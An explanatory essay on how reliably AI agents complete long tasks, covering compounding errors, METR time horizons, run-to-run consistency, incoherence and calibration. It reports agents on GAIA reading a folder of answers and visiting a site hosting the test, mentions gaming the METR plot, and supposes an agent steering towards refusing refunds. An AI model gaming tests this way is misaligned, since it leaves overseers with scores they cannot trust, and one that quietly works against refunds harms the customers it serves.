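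Many language models also learn from rewards for their own attempts. Those attempts include mistakes, so the models practise in some of the situations their mistakes create. Sinha and colleagues trace this idea to a 2015 proposal by Ranzato and colleagues to train models to correct their own errors instead of adding to them. Outsiders can't tell how many such situations a commercial model practised, or whether any involved a customer who was wrongly promised a refund. Ross and Bagnell's result therefore explains how errors can compound, but we need experiments to find out whether they do in these models.

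### A long task with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If the first word is "apple" (12) and the second is "chair" (−5), the correct total is 12 after the first turn and 7 after the second.

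They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 words.

Under the simple formula, a 50% chance of success at 15 steps would mean about 95.5% accuracy per step, which is lower than a nearly perfect start would suggest. The researchers found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline wasn't just the result of carrying an old error forward.

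This is relevant to the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where models started correctly and later made mistakes. A model can understand a procedure and still make a mistake when it has to repeat the procedure hundreds of times. For an airline, though, a wrong refund costs the same whether the agent misunderstood the rule or lost track of the steps while applying it.

### Models that see their own mistakes make more

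Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer, or because it contained more and more wrong answers. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers whose error rate they chose, then measured the model's accuracy on the hundredth turn.

Even when the record contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they also became less accurate when it did. The researchers call this effect of past errors "self-conditioning".

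One likely reason errors grow is that a model learns to continue text in the way it has been going. This is useful when the text contains good examples, but if a record is full of wrong totals, another wrong total is a plausible continuation.

Thinking before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to write a chain of thought were about as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. The researchers offer two explanations. Training by reward may have made the models aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also deleted the models' earlier chains of thought, so they approached each turn more independently. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their previous answers.

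Telling models to check their work was less effective. Gemma models did better at first, but the checks used up their available context and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better, but this method suits the task unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

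Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words without a chain of thought, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with one. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one fatal mistake in 10,000 additions.

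Self-conditioning may still affect agents working on ordinary tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed trajectories from three agent tests and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. In one shopping task, for example, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from planted errors, because people had to judge each case, and an agent may repeat a bad search because it has no better idea.

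### Is there a law of decay?

If an agent has the same chance p of getting each step right, its chance of getting all n steps right should be pⁿ. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a law of this form, based on 10,664 trajectories from nine models. In three of the four tasks, the agent receives instructions one at a time, such as updates to several account balances. In the fourth, it follows a hidden chain with a tool that reveals only the next link. A program checks every answer exactly.

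Mittal fitted three kinds of curve to each combination of model and task, and the geometric curve pⁿ fitted best in 28 of 36 cases. But there were at most five task lengths to fit in each case, and the results on the hidden chain look different:

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
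| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

If Qwen2.5-72B had the same risk of error at each link, its score of 87% at eight links would imply about 76% at sixteen, but it scored only 13%. The smallest model in the table improved after its first collapse. The scores are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, so each may be based on only 15 attempts.

Some of Mittal's other figures also conflict with a constant risk of error per step. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long trajectories to 44% in the last third. From an average accuracy of 61%, the paper projects 42% success on tasks of eight steps and 24% on tasks of 100. But raising 0.61 to the number of steps gives only 2% for eight steps and practically zero for 100. Averaging over models with very different accuracies could produce numbers like the paper's.

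One experiment in the paper compares full and shortened contexts at the same number of steps. Success fell faster when the software removed older parts of the conversation, which seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference, because an agent that tracks several accounts can lose more of the information it needs than an agent that needs only the latest total. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. The comparison suggests that shortening the context doesn't always help, but it can't rule out that long contexts also reduce success.

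The models in this study included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which were old by 2026. The study is reasonable evidence that some agents fail suddenly as a chain of steps gets longer, but poor evidence that current agents generally do.

### Longer tasks are not always harder tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten openly available models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, with 23,392 attempts in total. Average success was 76.3% on tasks that would take a person up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of up to half an hour, 50.5% on tasks of up to two hours, and 52.1% on longer ones.

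The kind of task mattered as much as its length. With partial credit for completed parts of a task, the average score in programming fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Reading takes people a long time, but a model can read a file in one step, so a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls. A programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

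Khanal and colleagues claim that success fell faster as tasks got longer than it would have if errors were independent. They assume that the two-hour tasks have four times as many steps as the shortest ones. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so with independent errors it should have solved 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the two-hour tasks, but it solved 22.2%.

The same calculation gives the opposite result for most of their models. DeepSeek V3 solved 92.9% of the shortest tasks, which predicts 74% on the two-hour tasks, but it solved 84.8% of them. Eight of the ten models did better than predicted at that length, though some only slightly. The step ratios are also guesses, so this data can't establish that errors compound faster than independent ones would. If anything, it suggests they compound more slowly.

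For GLM-4.5 Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, the share of attempts that ended before completing even the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues see this as a sign that one error leads to another, but a simpler explanation is that the longest tasks were probably harder from the start. Errors have little time to accumulate before the first part is finished.

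### Documents damaged by repeated editing

An agent's mistakes can persist in the files it changes as well as in its conversation. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 kinds of work, from accounting to music notation.

Their method uses reversible edits. For example, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final ledger matches the original. A program written for each type of document compares the two versions. For a recipe, it ignores a change from 200 g to 0.2 kg of butter but penalises a change from 200 g to 800 g.

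The researchers chained ten of these round trips together, making 20 edits, and tested 19 models. Each edit took place in a new session, so the model received the current documents but no record of the earlier conversation. The three best models lost about a quarter of the original content on average, as measured by these scores:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | If every round trip kept the same share as the first |
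|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

The last column shows what the simple formula predicts from each model's first round trip. All three models did better. When the researchers continued to 100 edits, GPT-5.4 still scored nearly 60%, although the formula predicts about 5%. The damage kept growing, but more and more slowly.

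About 80% or more of each model's total loss came from round trips in which the score fell by at least ten points. Only 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's runs included any such drop. A user would therefore see many clean edits and then, occasionally, a badly damaged document, a pattern the averages don't show. Scores after two edits were also a poor guide to later scores. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20, GPT-5 had fallen to 48% and Kimi K2.5 to 64%.

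This kind of error is harder to repair than a wrong running total, which a model can recompute if it has the full list of words. If a model overwrites 200 g of butter with 800 g, the next session may receive nothing that shows the original amount. The best models' losses came mostly from wrong content, while weaker models tended to delete content, which a reader might notice more easily.

Familiarity also seems to matter. In Python, 17 of the 19 models kept at least 98% of the content, the researchers' threshold for being ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met that threshold in only 11 of the 52 areas. Python is common in training data, but it also has strict rules, and programs can check it during training, so the benchmark can't separate these causes.

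Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running programs. The models' final scores fell by about six points on average, and GPT-5.4's fell by about three. The researchers describe their harness as basic, and the models often rewrote whole files when a small change would have been enough. A company's own software might prevent much of the damage by keeping old versions or limiting what an edit can change.

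Scores are improving quickly. After 20 edits, GPT-4o kept only 14.7%, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, kept 71.5%. The benchmark's newest models are from early 2026, so it doesn't show how much damage later models do.

### METR's time horizons

Many tasks can't easily be divided into steps, so METR measures their length by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve to each agent's results and defines the agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the predicted chance is 80%. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a human expert two hours in minutes.

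The tasks mainly involve software, cybersecurity and machine learning. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve relating success to the logarithm of the time a human needs, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6, which multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 with every doubling. The same analysis excludes tests in which most models have a slope below 0.25, because task length is then a poor predictor of whether an agent will succeed.

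Horizons have grown quickly. In its first paper, METR estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. In May 2026, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. If errors simply compound, an agent whose horizon doubles has halved its rate of fatal errors.

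### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

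S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

This is the pⁿ model with minutes instead of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If h is the 50% horizon, we find the 80% horizon by solving 2^(−t/h) = 0.8, which gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.322h.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes, fairly close to METR's estimate of 15. Judging by eye, Ord found that his curve fitted about as well as METR's across six agents, but he called for a proper statistical test.

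People did not follow the same curve. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12. Ord's paper says that a constant failure rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the correct figure is 0.4%, which makes the gap between the prediction and human performance even larger. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

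Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, fitted the theory badly. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. From that, Ord's rule predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's curve gave 27 minutes.

### What a mix of easy and hard tasks does

Tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent, and this alone can produce such a gap. Imagine that an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but its half-life is 12 hours on two thirds of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other third. Its average success on tasks of length t, in minutes, is

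S(t) = ⅔ × 2^(−t/720) + ⅓ × 2^(−t/30).

This average falls to 80% at about 33 minutes and to 50% at about five hours. If all tasks had the same five-hour half-life, the average would fall to 80% at 97 minutes. It falls sooner because the hard tasks lower the average even at short lengths. At five hours, the agent fails almost all of the hard tasks but completes about three quarters of the easy ones, which keeps the average at 50%.

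A mixture like this also makes the failure rate appear to drop as a task goes on. An agent that has got through the first two hours is probably working on an easy task, so it is less likely to fail in the next hour even though it hasn't become more careful. The same effect could explain why the damage slowed in DELEGATE-52, where some documents were fragile and others survived every edit.

In February 2026, after a new analysis of METR's data, Ord withdrew his assumption of a constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, adopted a curve with one more parameter, k:

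S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls with time if k is below 1. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for models, all below 1, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. Ord had noted in a footnote to his first paper that a mixture of tasks could cause a falling rate.

We can compare what each curve predicts for Opus 4.5, starting from its 50% horizon of 289 minutes:

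| Curve | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve with its average slope of 0.6 | 58 minutes |
| Falling failure rate with k = 0.6 | 44 minutes |
| METR's curve fitted to Opus 4.5 | 27 minutes |

A falling rate explains most of the gap but not all of it. Ord expected the new analysis to explain the rest by giving Opus 4.5 a lower value of k, closer to the human one. It did not, and he says he is puzzled. This may be due to chance, because there are few very long tasks. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* counts only six samples between two and four hours in the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR also revised its tasks, and METR (2026) reports that the new horizons of 14 models mostly lay within the old margins of error, which were wide.

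The choice of curve matters most for work that has to be reliable. Opus 4.5 would have a 99% horizon of about four minutes with a constant failure rate, but only about 15 seconds with k at 0.6. Ord concludes that nobody knows these horizons with any confidence, because we can't tell from the data which curve is right for very short tasks.

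## Does the same agent succeed every time on the same task?

METR's time horizons average over repeated attempts, so they don't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or different tasks each time. If an airline's agent handles the same request correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, the airline doesn't know which requests to stop giving it.

### Why identical requests get different answers

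The most obvious reason runs differ is that the software draws tokens at random. Suppose that at each of 20 points in a task, a model assigns a probability of 95% to one continuation and 5% to another. Two runs make the same choice at any one point with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so they agree at all 20 points only 14% of the time. Many of these differences are harmless, because two wordings of the same refusal usually lead to the same result.

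Developers can remove the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the token with the highest score. Even then, commercial models sometimes give different answers to the same request because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the result of a long sum. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right as 100, because it would round 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round that to 101.

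Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab explained in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) why the order of addition changes. Providers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips divide up each sum. The number of other customers at that moment can therefore change the last digits of a token's score. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks.

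The researchers asked one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

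An agent's environment can also vary between runs. A search engine may return different pages an hour later, and a website may be down. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, so the agent may receive different replies to the same message.

### How a small difference grows

One token can decide what an agent does next, whereas in a short biography it hardly matters whether the model names Queens or New York City. For example, the customer who wants to move her basic economy flight 20 hours after booking it can get different answers in different runs. In one run, the agent begins its reply with "Unfortunately", explains that the airline doesn't allow changes, and stops there. She says goodbye without learning that she could have cancelled for a refund. In another run, the agent begins with "You can still" and offers the cancellation. After the first word, the two runs have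 different contexts, so the model calculates different probabilities for everything that follows.

Runs that begin differently may also end in the same way, for example if both look up the same reservation. The airline's small set of tools makes this fairly likely. On the open web, runs can diverge much more. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that reads a question slightly differently may follow an entirely different search strategy.

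### Fifteen models, five runs each

To measure how much agents vary, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, open files or run programs, and each has a short answer that a program can check. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, which the researchers cut from 50 tasks to 26 because an outside team had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. The agents scored significantly higher on the 26 verified tasks, so the low airline scores that others have published since 2024 are partly due to mistakes in the test.

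Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models (those trained to write a long chain of thought) don't allow this, so they ran with their default settings. Their results therefore vary partly because tokens are sampled at random, which has little effect on the other models' results.

The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways. GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. The test software made some tool calls time out or fail in other ways. Finally, the researchers changed the format of the data without changing its content, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.

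After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the transcripts for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or not verifying the customer's identity.

### A score for consistency

For each task, let p be the share of attempts that succeeded. The outcome-consistency score is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. For example, if an agent attempts four tasks five times each and succeeds five, four, two and zero times, its success rates (p) are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The tasks' scores are 1, 0.36, 0.04 and 1, which average 0.60. The agent's accuracy is 55%, because 11 of its 20 attempts succeeded.

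The first version of the study used a faulty formula. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the five attempts didn't all agree, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. The researchers corrected the mistake after four readers noticed it. In the example above, the old formula would have given 0.50.

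The corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. If we randomly pick two of an agent's five attempts at the same task, one will have succeeded and the other failed about 28% of the time at a score of 0.55, and about 8% of the time at 0.87.

An agent can get a high score by failing reliably. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds only 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14. With only five attempts, the score also understates inconsistency. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because some of its runs would agree by luck.

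### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues score overall reliability as the average of three parts: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's confidence predicts its results. Consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

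Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways, so its runs can vary more. Agents also chose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which the researchers take as a sign of unstable planning. This result is partly built into the comparison, because any two runs that match in order must also match in their mix of actions, so the mix can't match less often than the order.

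Newer models, and Claude models in particular, gave better-calibrated confidence ratings. Discrimination, which users need to know which answers to check, generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The newest models also broke fewer of the airline's rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation.

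Accuracy and reliability are on different scales, so it is difficult to judge how far reliability lags. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. But robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, so it had little room to rise.

The best agents look better when judged on outcome consistency alone. The four most accurate agents, at 75% to 80%, are also the four most consistent, scoring 0.81 to 0.87. The agents with accuracies between 28% and 71% score between 0.55 and 0.73. Some of this difference is arithmetic, since an agent that nearly always succeeds has few failures to make its results vary, but a customer would still benefit from the consistency.

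In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft that covered 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they could be wrong. If reliability kept improving at the same rate, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. The researchers don't expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that unpredictable failures would stop mattering if they were rare enough, but they put the accuracy needed for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%. None of the agents they tested comes close to that on either set of tasks.

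### Did rewording really do more harm than faults?

The 15 agents on Princeton University's tracker kept, on average, 97% of their accuracy when tools failed, 95% when formats changed and 86% when GPT-4o reworded the task. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, because one would expect a crashed server to reduce accuracy more than a casually worded request.

Few of these faults would have reached the agent, however. The software started a fault in 20% of tool calls, but the paper's pseudocode shows that it then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so only about 2% of all calls would have returned an error to the agent. An agent that made ten calls per task would have seen no errors in about four tasks out of five. The high score for faults may be due as much to the retries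 as to the agents.

The rewording may have been harsher than intended, because GPT-4o was supposed to keep the meaning exactly the same and may not always have done so. In one of the paper's examples, a passenger's three checked bags become three bags "with me", which sounds like hand luggage. That example comes from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results, but it shows how a paraphrase can change the request. We can't conclude from these figures that agents generally handle broken tools better than unusual wording.

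An earlier problem with GAIA could have distorted the results more seriously. The agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website hosting a copy of the test. The researchers blocked both routes before the final version. The remaining limits they list are that they used only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each, and that a language model judged whether the agents had broken rules. They also warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be in practice.

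### A hundred everyday tasks, three times each

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger set of repeated runs. It tested 12 models on 100 tasks that people commonly give to personal assistants, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill, based on more than 10 million real requests. Each task comes with a folder of files, typically almost 200, some of which are out of date or contradict one another. The models ran in five harnesses, but one model couldn't run in one of them, which left 59 pairs of model and harness. Each pair attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 53,100 attempts.

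GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, succeeding in 62.5% of single attempts. At least one of its three attempts succeeded on 75.1% of tasks, and all three succeeded on 48.8%.

If Astra had the same 62.5% chance of success on every task, at least one of three attempts would succeed 94.7% of the time (1 − 0.375³), and all three would succeed 24.4% of the time (0.625³). The real figures are much closer together, because Astra succeeded every time on about half of the tasks, failed every time on a quarter, and had mixed results on only the remaining 26.3%. Much of its failure is therefore concentrated in particular tasks, as GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were in Humanity's First Exam.

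The same is true of weaker models:

| Model | One attempt | All three attempts | All three, if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.2% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 10.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 0.9% |

Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Claude Opus 5.5 succeed almost equally often on a single attempt, but Opus more often succeeds three times in a row. The harness can make a similar difference. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded slightly more often in Claude Code than in Pi, a simpler harness (63.0% against 61.0%), but it succeeded in all three attempts less often (44.7% against 48.3%). Someone choosing by the usual single-attempt score would pick Claude Code, the less dependable harness for this model.

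Overall scores hide this instability almost completely. In the Hermes harness, Astra's success rate was 64.7% and differed by only a fraction of a point between the first, second and third attempts, yet it succeeded in all three attempts on only 51.3% of tasks. Tasks that went wrong the second time were balanced by others that went right, so comparing total scores across runs would make the agent look consistent.

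### How much of the variation comes from grading?

A ShellBench attempt passes only if it meets all of its criteria, usually seven or eight. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that settled the question of budget and timing. Of 531 attempts by all the models, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name the right files. An agent could give the same good recommendation three times and pass only once.

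When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%. Whether the higher score is fairer depends on whether the user cares which file the agent relied on. Someone who has to approve a payment might, but someone who wants dinner won't.

The grader was also inconsistent. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the 12 models in the comparison, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When it graded 40 finished pieces of work repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Some of the 26.3% of cases in which Astra's results differed must therefore reflect the grader and not the agent. The grader agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on individual criteria, but nobody has checked its verdicts on whole tasks against people's. The lead author works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, though the differences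 between harnesses were small on average.

### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues ask in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) whether the mistakes of more capable models will be mostly systematic, recurring on every attempt, or mostly random, appearing on some attempts but not others. The researchers ask this because a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal poses a different danger from one that behaves erratically.

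They use a standard result from statistics, which splits average squared error into bias squared plus variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "incoherence". A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0.

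Researchers repeatedly gave models the same multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became. The effect of model size varied between experiments. On easy questions, the random share tended to be smaller in larger models, but on hard ones it stayed about the same or grew. The researchers concluded that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

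Longer reasoning is associated with more incoherence, but that may only be because hard questions take longer. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question and still found more incoherence in the longer ones. However, an attempt may be long because it has already gone wrong and the model is trying one idea after another. When the researchers allowed a model to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly, which suggests that long reasoning is more often a result of going wrong than a cause of it.

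Measuring incoherence as a share causes a second difficulty. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose that an agent succeeds at a task with probability p. Its average squared error is 1 − p. The systematic part is (1 − p)², the random part is p(1 − p), and the random share is

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

For a single task of this kind, incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, equals the success rate. If an agent improves from 20% to 80%, its incoherence quadruples, although its variance is 0.16 in both cases and its total error falls by three quarters. Hägele and colleagues average over many questions and also use other measures of error, so their results don't reduce to this formula. But variance's share of the error can still grow because systematic error has shrunk, as it usually does in more capable models.

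An agent can also pursue the same goal every time and still get random results. For example, an agent that tried to avoid paying refunds might succeed with some customers and fail with others, and the measure would count much of its error as incoherence.

We can apply the same split to ShellBench. When three attempts at a task have mixed results, two of the three pairs disagree, so two of Astra's attempts at the same task disagree about 17.5% of the time. The random part of its error is half of that, or 0.088, out of a total error of 0.375, so about 23% of its error is random. For the average pair of model and harness, the random part is 0.110 out of 0.556, or about 20%. Astra is therefore slightly more incoherent than average when measured by the random share of its error, but both the random part and the rest of its error are smaller than average.

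## Can an agent tell when it is likely to fail?

An airline could use an agent that fails on a quarter of its requests if the agent warned staff before most of those failures. GPT-6 Astra failed all three attempts on about a quarter of ShellBench's tasks, so a good warning signal could in principle identify many of the tasks the model can't do.

### Three signals of confidence

Researchers turn the token probabilities that the model already calculates into an uncertainty score by averaging the negative logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities or by calculating entropy. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many candidates. This takes almost no extra computation, but Oh and colleagues point out that outsiders can't consistently get these probabilities from most leading models.

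Checking whether repeated answers agree works with any model, because it only requires running the model several times and comparing the results. But eight runs cost eight times as much as one. The check also misses any mistake that the model makes every time. If the airline's agent always overlooks the 24-hour rule, all eight runs will give the same wrong refusal.

Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This takes little extra compute and works with any model, but the number is just more generated text, and there is no theoretical guarantee that it matches the model's success rate.

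### Why a probable sentence can be wrong

Suppose a customer asks whether she can get a refund. The model gives "Yes, you can" a probability of 0.4, "You're eligible for a refund" 0.35, "We can refund that" 0.2 and "No" 0.05. No reply has a probability above 0.4, but the three that mean "yes" total 0.95. Some methods therefore add up the probabilities of replies with the same meaning. Lin and colleagues note that this is harder with actions, where the consequence is what matters. For example, two cancellation calls can differ by only one digit but cancel different reservations.

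Length also distorts the score, because a message's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks as the message gets longer. A long, careful explanation can therefore look less certain than a short refusal.

Even the 95% is only the probability that the model will output "yes", given its context. If the agent misread the booking time earlier, offering a refund may be by far the most probable reply and still be wrong.

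### How training changes calibration

Models can partly recognize their own limits. Lin and colleagues recount that Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that sufficiently large models, given suitable prompts, were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions and could to some extent judge whether their own claims were valid. The same study found that training on human preferences could make models more overconfident.

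OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed a similar change. Before the later stages of training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the multiple-choice options A, B, C and D closely matched how often those options were correct, but afterwards they matched less well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints this result and explains why the early model was well calibrated.

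Next-token training penalises a model by −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a certain kind of text is followed by one token 60% of the time and by another 40% of the time. A model that gives the first token 80% and the second 20% has an average penalty of 0.78, while a model that gives them 60% and 40% has an average penalty of 0.67. Because overconfidence raises the penalty, training tends to remove overconfidence.

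A reward for correct answers has no such effect. Suppose a model has two candidate answers, the first with a 60% chance of being right and the second with a 40% chance. If it chooses the first with probability q, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q. This is highest when q is 1, so training pushes the model towards choosing the first answer every time, even though it is right only 60% of the time.

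Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that rewards based only on whether the answer is correct often harm calibration and lead to more wrong answers in other kinds of problem. They asked models to state their confidence with each answer and added the Brier score to the reward. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.40 if it always claims certainty and 0.24 if it states 60%. Adding this score improved both accuracy and calibration, so training by reward does not have to make models overconfident. In their agent tests, Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models can also be better calibrated than older ones.

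### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

Kalai and Vempala's proof implies that a model trained only to predict the next token will make up some arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, gives this as the reason hallucinations are not inevitable.

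Most tests reward guessing over answering "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure will therefore score lower on average than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while WildBench gave partial credit.

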